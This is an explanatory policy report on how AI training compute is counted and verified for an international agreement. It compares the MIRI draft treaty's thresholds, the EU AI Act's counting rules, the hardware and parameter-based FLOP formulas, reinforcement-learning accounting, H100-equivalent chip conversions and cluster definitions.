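# Measuring and verifying AI training compute for an international agreement

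## What a limit on training compute is, and why it must be counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations computers perform to make an AI model. A limit on training compute forbids, or puts under supervision, any training that takes more than a stated number of operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two such numbers that have appeared in law. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of training above 10^26 operations.

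Those rules apply to companies that a government can inspect and punish. An international agreement to limit or pause AI training would apply to states that distrust one another. Each state would want a quantity that all of them calculate the same way and that it could check on its rivals' territory. No such agreement exists as of early December 2026.

### How developers make a model, and what the chips do

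A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are used in a fixed pattern of calculations, called the architecture. In pre-training, the main training run, a computer passes text through the model piece by piece. It compares the model's prediction of the next piece with the actual next piece, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A large model goes through trillions of pieces of text in this way, after which it predicts text well but is still a poor assistant.

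Post-training is all training after the main run. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference means running a trained model without changing its parameters, as when a chatbot answers a question. The same chips can do both training and inference, which makes it harder to tell from outside which one a data centre is doing.

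Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing enormous numbers of these operations at once, and developers link thousands of such chips for a large run. Total FLOP measures an amount of computing, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the capacity of hardware, much as litres measure an amount of water and litres per second measure the flow from a tap. Heim and Koessler give the example of NVIDIA's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and a thousand chips perform about 1.9 × 10^23. Real workloads reach only part of a chip's rated speed, so the true totals are lower.

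A training run can reach the same total compute with many chips in a short time or a few chips over a long time. NVIDIA's H100, a later chip that is the usual yardstick, has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At full speed, a thousand H100s would perform 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days, and sixteen would take about two years. Capping the size of a run therefore does not limit how much hardware anyone may own, and an owner whose hardware is capped can still do a larger run by taking longer.

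### Why compute rather than capability

People who want a limit worry about what a model can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained. But a developer can estimate the training FLOP in advance from the model size and quantity of data it has chosen.

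A limit that takes effect after training may come too late. Scher and colleagues argue that if a finished model can do catastrophic harm, governments have to control inference as well as training, which calls for more invasive measures.

Compute also leaves physical traces. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief written by independent scientists for the UN Scientific Advisory Board, contrasts computing hardware with data and algorithms, which anyone can copy. Chips sit in large buildings and draw power, and a state can stop a buyer from getting them.

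The chips also come from very few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher draft, NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. The UN board estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. A handful of firms could therefore tell inspectors where most new capacity went, at least while the supply chain remains this concentrated.

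Heim and Koessler add that, for a given architecture and training method, a developer who cuts compute to evade a threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. They also note that an outside party, such as the company renting out the chips, can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. This is harder between geopolitical rivals. The UN board warns that hardware would have to detect and respond to tampering, and it reports that experts disagree sharply about building verification into chips. Some think it could reach production at scale in two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible.

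The main objection is that compute is only a rough proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, concede that some models trained with a great deal of compute may be of little concern, while some trained with little could pose significant risks. Post-training is one reason the proxy is rough. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning in 2024 usually used around 1% of the main run's compute.

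The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. On that trend, a training run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 would produce a model about as capable as one that took 4 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, which is about the estimated training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. A fixed compute limit therefore allows more capable models every year. Heim and Koessler expect this change to be gradual. Scher and colleagues are more concerned, because progress can come in jumps that don't show up in an average. By the same estimates, the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

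How serious the objection is depends on how the threshold is used. Heim and Koessler want it as an initial filter. Models above it get closer scrutiny, and regulators test their capabilities to decide which precautions apply. If the filter catches a harmless model, its developer has some extra paperwork. Under a treaty that bans training above the threshold outright, the same mistake would stop a harmless model from being built, and a dangerous model below the threshold may not face any other check. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary measures triggered by compute alone, provided that regulators can lift them if they prove unnecessary. A compute-based ban can perhaps be defended on those terms, but then someone must have the authority to raise or lower the threshold and the evidence to know when to do so.

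### The MIRI draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the running example here because it gives figures for almost everything, though they call these figures best guesses. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. MIRI's technical governance team published it in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition, other states would join, and a new Coalition Technical Body would run inspections and propose changes to the thresholds.

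The draft sets three thresholds for training. The last column of the table gives the calculated time sixteen H100s would need to reach each threshold at their full rated speed.

| Total FLOP | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^22 | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 1 week |
| Above 10^23 | Ban, if the run is post-training | 10 weeks |
| Above 10^24 | Ban on all training | 2 years |

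Anyone may train a model using less than 10^22 FLOP without asking permission. Above that threshold, a developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data, and estimate the total FLOP. Both American and Chinese on-site inspectors must then approve the run in writing before it begins. The technical body could also make exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and some of the excepted runs could exceed even 10^24 FLOP.

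Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that were already above the 10^24 ban threshold by mid-2025. They defend the low threshold as a buffer against better algorithms, and point out that arms treaties have often set limits below existing stocks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made its signatories scrap dozens of capital ships. The stricter limit on post-training is meant for models that already exist. Anyone can download the parameters of many of these models, and a treaty cannot recall them, but it can still stop people from making large changes to them. The draft therefore treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training.

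A fourth number is a hardware threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the capacity of mixed chips as a number of H100s. States would have to register any cluster above this threshold and move it into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to what a well-funded university laboratory owns.

Scher and colleagues intend the hardware threshold to support the compute limits by making an illegally large run too slow to be practical for anyone who stays below it. An unregistered cluster of exactly sixteen H100s would need two years at full speed to reach the ban at 10^24 FLOP, and perhaps four years in practice, so the threshold works for that limit. It works less well for post-training, because the same cluster could reach 10^23 FLOP in ten weeks at full speed or five months at half speed, and a patient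 violator might accept that.

### Four things an agreement can limit

The MIRI draft combines limits on four different objects, which other proposals often take singly.

An agreement can limit the total FLOP used in a training run. This is closest to the agreement's purpose, since the run produces the model, but a foreign government cannot see the size of a run from outside the building. An agreement can also limit or register a stock of chips, measured in H100-equivalents. Inspectors can count chips to learn what the owner could do with them, but the count doesn't show how the owner uses them.

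That gap is why rules on how chips are used are needed. Under the draft, a monitored facility must be able to show that its chips are not performing prohibited training, and must shut down if it cannot. A policy can also limit mainly how chips are used. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the US government could require AI companies to devote, for example, 70% of their compute to inference for outside customers, with no cap on any single run.

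Finally, an agreement can limit research. Scher and colleagues include this limit in their draft reluctantly, because of the drift described above. If methods keep improving, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks by a factor of three each year, until even ordinary consumer computers fall within the range. The research limit therefore protects all the numerical limits, but it can't be expressed as a number itself because research has no unit. Inspectors can add up FLOP or chips, but they need judgement to decide whether a paper "dramatically" (the draft's word) reduces the compute that a general-purpose system needs. Scher and colleagues observe that treaties tend to use numerical caps because these prevent disputes over the meaning of words.

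### Why the question became live in 2026

When MIRI published its draft, its own researchers wrote that the political will for it did not exist. The following summer, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter's own page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means deliberately delaying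 the date at which AI of a given capability arrives. The letter does not specify a threshold or call for an immediate pause.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Fortune on 12 September that the American and Chinese presidents should strike a deal on AI. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Altman did not think this would be hard, saying, "This is like a one-page document." A promise might be that short, but MIRI's version, with its definitions, registers, inspections and appendices, is more than fifty pages long.

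In November OpenAI's leaders turned to limits on capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a better algorithm shows up in the score at once. But measuring it requires somebody to train the model, at least in part, and then let others test it. Companies that admit each other's auditors could work with that. A government looking for a secret project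 abroad would have no model to test, but it could still look for the chips.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have moved much less. At a summit in Washington on 25 September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They reached no binding agreement (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). At a second meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Trump said the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes,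 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

One point of substance did come out of Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both presidents want a human involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That concerns military use of AI and does not limit training. Bessent also insisted that American laboratories must keep their lead, which Scher and colleagues admit their agreement would give up.

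The US and China already use chips in their rivalry. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said China was ordering few of the NVIDIA chips it may still buy while it tries to build its own supply chain, and he thought China was many years behind. If China succeeds, the parties to a treaty could no longer rely on a few suppliers outside China to account for the chips there.

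## Counting the operations in a training run

Either of two short multiplications gives the total FLOP of a training run. One uses the chips and how long they ran, and the other uses the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. Deciding which computing counts as part of the run is harder than the arithmetic, and it can change the total more than any measurement error.

States negotiating a limit would face both questions, which the European Union has already had to settle because its AI Act attaches legal duties to training above 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 applies that threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed rules for what "cumulative" should include to the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The Commission's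 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out somewhat different rules.

### From the chips

The hardware formula is:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed × running time × utilisation

Peak speed is the manufacturer's rated speed in FLOP/s, and utilisation is the share of that speed the workload achieves. Erben and colleagues put utilisation between 20% and 60% for language-model training. Chips lose time waiting for data to move through memory and for the results of other calculations. Breakdowns matter much less. While Meta was training Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, which lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

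Utilisation is also the hardest figure for outsiders to learn. In a European Commission example, the developer of a language model reported 370,000 hours of H100 time. At a rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 20% utilisation the total would be 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and at 60% it would be 7.9 × 10^23. Someone who knows the chips and the hours exactly can therefore still be wrong by a factor of three.

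### From the model

The other formula needs no information about hardware:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. The computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to correct the model. It calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer so that layer can be corrected too. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 4 more operations. If a developer freezes part of a model during fine-tuning, the computer can skip calculating the corrections to that part, and the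 count there falls from 6 to 4.

"Active" matters because of an architecture called mixture-of-experts, which divides a model into many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 600 billion parameters might use 40 billion for any one token. Erben and colleagues count only those 40 billion, because the other 560 billion aren't used in any operations on that token. Counting all 600 billion would overstate the number of operations by a factor of fifteen.

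Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a simpler case because it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. The simple formula gives about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to others in the same passage, because the computation it requires depends on the passage's length. Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000. A detailed calculation that includes attention at these lengths gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula's total is about 6% lower. The gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long passages.

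An outsider needs to know the model's size and the amount of training data to apply this formula, and companies often treat these as trade secrets. The number of chips and how long they ran are less sensitive. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware formula.

### Why the two totals differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work that found a difference of at most a factor of two. Given the spread in their own comparison, the difference is probably larger than that for some models.

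Guesses about utilisation explain part of the gap, but the two formulas also measure slightly different things. The chips perform the attention calculations and small operations that the simple model formula ignores. Many developers also save memory by throwing away intermediate results in the forward pass and recalculating them during the backward pass. Recalculating all of them adds the equivalent of another forward pass, so the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the formula's 6. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out of their count.

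Comparing the totals from the hardware formula and the model formula is only useful if they are independent, and often they aren't. Developers commonly report utilisation as "model FLOP utilisation", which they calculate from the model's size and the number of tokens it processes per second. Using that figure in the hardware formula gives the same total as the model formula. An independent total requires a utilisation figure measured on the chips themselves.

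Erben and colleagues want developers to report both totals and regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, though their annex specifies the harmonic mean instead. When one total is twice the other, the geometric mean is 1.41 times the lower figure and the harmonic mean is 1.33 times. Averaging makes sense if most developers report honestly and their errors are random, but between rival states it would reward cheating. A government that halved one of its two totals would lower the official figure by 29%, and a twofold gap between the totals wouldn't look unusual. A treaty would do better to use the higher total until the developer has explained the difference.

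The Commission accepts either method, provided the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the threshold, without breaking the reporting rule. Under a ban, the parties would need to agree whether the estimate or the top of its margin must stay below the limit.

### Low-precision arithmetic

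A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but the arithmetic faster. Each halving roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, though the gain varies somewhat in practice. For NVIDIA's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower connections, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits and 1.5 × 10^15 at 8 bits.

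Both EU documents count every operation as one, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that, for the same number of operations, precision makes only a marginal difference to a model's capability. If an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, a developer could switch to 8 bits and report half the total for a model that was nearly as good.

Counting all operations equally creates a problem for limits on hardware, though. By training in 8-bit precision at double the 16-bit speed, the MIRI draft's unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP ban in one year instead of two, and the 10^23 FLOP post-training limit in five weeks instead of ten. Negotiators who define an H100-equivalent by its 16-bit speed would have to fix a conversion to 8-bit, or set the chip threshold low enough to account for violators who train in 8-bit.

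*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) quotes the threshold in the revoked US executive order as 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Naming both kinds matters because developers could get around a limit on floating-point operations alone by having chips calculate with whole numbers instead.

Erben and colleagues themselves suggest an adjustment that would conflict with the principle of counting all operations equally. BitNet, an experimental design, shrinks parameters to about one bit each, which lets simple additions replace most multiplications. For such models, they write, the 6 in the formula could fall as low as 0.16. They divide 6 by 38 because a BitNet operation uses about a thirty-eighth of the energy of a 16-bit one, but using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. With a coefficient of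 0.16, a BitNet model with the size and training data of Llama 3.1 405B would count as 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's limit, instead of 3.8 × 10^25.

### What belongs in the total

Erben and colleagues propose counting a piece of computing if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Developers need not track minor activities in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them.

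The AI Act's language is broader. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission interprets this to mean that developers should generally count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions.

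| Computing | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count, unless the data is public |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merging specialised copies of a model | Count the shared base once, plus each copy's extra training | Count the training of all the merged parameters |
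| Building a model out of several finished models | Count only the largest | Count the training of all of them |

Developers test ideas in many smaller runs before a final one. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. At two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. Final runs may account for a higher share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to keep chips less busy. Erben and colleagues argue that experiments advance the whole field, much as published research does, so their cost doesn't belong to any one model. Leaving experiments out of a model's total is defensible under a limit on individual runs, since each experiment is also a run and has to stay below the threshold. But the final run's total is a poor measure of how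 much computing a country needed to develop the model.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it if the text could be reused to train other models. Their reasons are practical. An auditor can't easily tell which model wrote a given text. The compute per example has no standard value either, because a developer might generate ten answers or a hundred to get one good one. And a developer who bought the same data would have no generation compute to count. They acknowledge that recital 111 suggests otherwise, since it lists synthetic data generation by name.

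The Commission followed the recital. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computing used to generate all 100 counts. Public data is excepted because it may be indistinguishable from other text on the internet. The exception also lets developers easily reduce their totals by publishing the data they have generated.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Erben and colleagues count the compute used to run the teacher to produce the student's training signals, but neither they nor the Commission counts the compute used to train the teacher. A student can therefore be much more capable than its compute total suggests. Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward each student would also be hard to justify, because one teacher can be used to train hundreds of students. The student's developer may not know how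 much compute the teacher's training took. For example, Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, and MiniMax presumably had no access to Anthropic's training records. Teachers that existed before a treaty came into force would be the hardest for it to address, because no limit applied to their training.

**Merged models.** Developers can average the parameters of several models, or use finished models as the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the result as 10^25 FLOP, because combining models seldom adds much capability. The Commission's rule adds the ten together, for a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could hide compute by merging models, but have seen no evidence that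 any do. Developers have had little reason to so far, but a ban would create one, because ten teams could each train a model just below the limit and merge the results. Adding up the compute overstates what the merged model can do, but it is the safer rule for a ban.

Companies update their models so often that it can be unclear where one training run ends and the next begins. Under the European Commission's rule, a developer who starts from existing parameters must count the compute that produced them. A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, alongside its main threshold of 10^26. A separate limit of this kind only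 works if someone adds up successive rounds. If inspectors applied MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 to each round separately, a developer could do twenty rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP, a total of 1.8 × 10^24, without breaking it.

Exclusions also make the hardware formula less reliable. Chip logs show how much arithmetic a machine did, but when an experiment and a final run share the machine, inspectors can't tell from the logs how much each one used. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques for this reason, although their own rules exclude several. Counting everything a cluster did would be crude, but inspectors could check the total without knowing what each job was for.

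### Reinforcement learning

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning is inference, because the model has to generate the attempts it learns from. Generating an attempt requires only forward passes, so it takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, while training on the attempt takes the usual 6. If the developer trains once on every attempt, generation makes up a quarter of the operations. If it trains on only one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations for every 6 used in training, and a rule that counts only parameter updates would leave out 77% of the total.

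In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search through possible continuations before each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only the training updates would include less than 0.2% of the operations.

Erben and colleagues count this self-play in full. The positions depended on how well the program was playing at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program, so they pass the second test. The same reasoning applies to a language model's attempts. The European Commission doesn't mention such attempts, but its rule on private synthetic data seems to include them, even the discarded ones. The Commission leaves out the training of reward models, the auxiliary models that score the attempts.

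How much this matters depends on the share of training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, and the public evidence is patchy. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, they cite an estimate of about 20% for all post-training, and they say that a year earlier they would not have expected such a shift. If R1 took 4 or 5 × 10^24 FLOP in total, its post-training alone would have been eight to ten times MIRI's limit.

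Reports from 2026 suggest that the share has kept growing. Kourabi and Patel wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (January 2026) that the leading laboratories were concentrating on scaling up reinforcement learning, but they gave no percentage. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model took more compute than pre-training the base model. This is a second-hand account on an agency's blog and concerns a specialised coding model.

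*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect reinforcement learning's share to grow. It fitted a formula for how pre-training and reinforcement learning together affect performance, then used it to estimate the best way to divide a given amount of computing. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total. This result extrapolates to models that weren't trained for the study, and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin. Leading companies don't publish how they divide their computing, so any typical share that a treaty relied on would be a guess.

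Reinforcement learning also complicates the hardware formula because it involves inference, where chips achieve lower utilisation than in training. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 15–35% for pre-training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix uses 1–10% for the latter. Suppose a developer spends equal chip time on both, with 25% utilisation in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then accounts for only 29% of the operations. An inspector who applied the 25% figure to the whole period would overstate the total number of operations by more than 40%.

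### One run under three rules

A hypothetical example shows how much the counting rule can matter. A developer trains a model with 20 billion active parameters on 6 trillion tokens, of which 300 billion are synthetic. An existing model with 100 billion active parameters wrote a trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best 300 billion and never published them. During reinforcement learning, the new model then generates 5 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the best 500 billion.

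| Step | Calculation | Updates only | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 20 billion × 6 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Training on the best attempts | 6 × 20 billion × 500 billion | 0.6 × 10^23 | 0.6 × 10^23 | 0.6 × 10^23 |
| Generating the attempts | 2 × 20 billion × 5 trillion | – | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Generating the synthetic data | 2 × 100 billion × 1 trillion | – | – | 2 × 10^23 |
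| **Total** | | **7.8 × 10^23** | **9.8 × 10^23** | **11.8 × 10^23** |

Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, the run is legal if only parameter updates count but illegal under the Commission's rule for cumulative compute. The Commission uses both rules, counting only parameter updates for models that don't pose systemic risk. Under Erben and colleagues' rule, the run is 2% below the limit, a margin much smaller than the error in either formula.

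Counting the attempts could make the reinforcement learning step illegal on its own. If the developer had applied the step to a model that predated the agreement, MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply. The updates alone use 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the limit, but the updates and attempts together use 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the limit.

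## Counting chips and defining a covered cluster

A limit on training runs also requires an inventory of chips. Counting the operations in a run only works if someone has declared the run, and unlisted chips can be used for runs that nobody declares. A thousand H100s working at 40% of their rated speed would take 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft bans training. Those chips would be about 0.005% of the H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

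Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring only new chips would not be enough, even though production is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small part of the world's total. They say the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, since a thousand hidden H100s can do the same training run whether the rest of the world has 20 million or 200 million. They argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough either, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

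### Converting unlike chips

An inventory that only counted chips would miss differences in their computing power. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. Josh You (2026) reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that their combined computing power grew faster still, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were faster.

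The usual conversion to H100-equivalents is based on speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of estimated sales, divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch chose 8-bit precision because the major laboratories now use it widely for both training and inference.

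The MIRI draft uses 16-bit speed instead, counting each H100 as 990 trillion FLOP/s. It also sets its threshold in "total processing power", which is speed multiplied by the number of bits. For most chips this product is the same at 8 bits as at 16, so their owners gain nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken NVIDIA as the main source of AI computing power in China, measured by the chips' rated speed, but cautions that real performance may differ. If Huawei's chips fall further short of their ratings than NVIDIA's do, a treaty based on ratings would count computing power that China can't use. Chinese negotiators would presumably ask for Huawei's chips to be counted at less than their rated speed, and someone would have to test the chips to decide how much less.

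Counting memory instead of speed can reverse the ranking of chips. NVIDIA's H20, a chip designed around US export controls, has a 16-bit speed of 148 TFLOP/s, less than half that of the older A100. But it has 96 GB of memory, against 80 GB for both the H100 and the larger version of the A100. An H20 therefore counts as 0.15 of an H100 by speed and 1.2 H100s by memory. The H800, another export version, equals the H100 in speed but would rank below it if the links between chips were counted. Both chips show that when a rule counts one property, manufacturers reduce that property and keep the others.

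The choice of measure affects growth rates too. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 using an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as speed. By this index, the world's capacity for agentic inference, meaning running models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The headline of a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, Darth Sahara's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), obscures this distinction by attributing the 4.6-fold growth to the total power of AI chips. According to the report, Blackwell, NVIDIA's newer generation, supplies almost three-quarters of the agentic inference capacity.

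Speed is still the natural first measure for a limit on training, since total FLOP is speed multiplied by time. Memory and the links between chips determine whether a group of chips can work together on one large model. MIRI's definition of a covered cluster now uses all three.

### What makes a cluster

The draft requires registration of any "covered chip cluster", which in the original 2025 version meant more than 16 H100-equivalents, or 15,840 TFLOP/s. That is the speed of two standard eight-chip H100 servers. Defining which chips belong to the same cluster is harder, because the definition must prevent an owner from reporting a large cluster as several smaller ones.

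Chips in the same place count together, even if no cable connects them, because the owner could connect them within hours. Chips in different places count together if the bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 gigabits per second. Chips on slower links also count together if they are networked to work on the same job, but an inspector needs evidence of what the chips are doing to apply that rule.

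MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the connections in AI data centres and faster than almost any home internet connection. When a model is trained on many machines, each machine usually holds a copy of the model, calculates corrections from its share of the data, and exchanges them with the others after every step. For a model with 40 billion parameters, one set of corrections at 16 bits each is 640 gigabits. Sending it takes 26 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and nearly 11 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, and the chips may sit idle during the transfer.

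A treaty would have to settle two ambiguities in this definition. The definition uses the *sum* of the bandwidth between machines, so 26 sites with a one-gigabit connection each might or might not be covered, depending on whether the sum is taken over the whole network. "Co-located" could also mean either in one room or on one campus.

Other proposals would require registration only for much larger clusters. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists their thresholds. Andrea Miotti and colleagues would regulate hardware above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, and Anthony Aguirre would regulate it above 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000. Both proposals would require a licence for runs above 10^25 FLOP. A hardware threshold has to be judged together with the run threshold, because the two determine how quickly an unregistered cluster could complete a run that large. Dividing the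 run threshold by the hardware threshold gives the shortest possible time, which is a little over three years under Miotti's numbers and 116 days under Aguirre's.

### The distributed-training gap

In April 2026, MIRI described a gap in the original definition and tried to close it. An evader could spread a training run over many small sites, each with fewer than 16 H100-equivalents and an ordinary internet connection. The draft already banned this, because the sites would be working together. But no single site would have to register, and if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network. The draft was written on the assumption that slow connections would make such a network impractical. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) re-examines that assumption with a review of published experiments and a simulator that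 extrapolates from them to larger networks.

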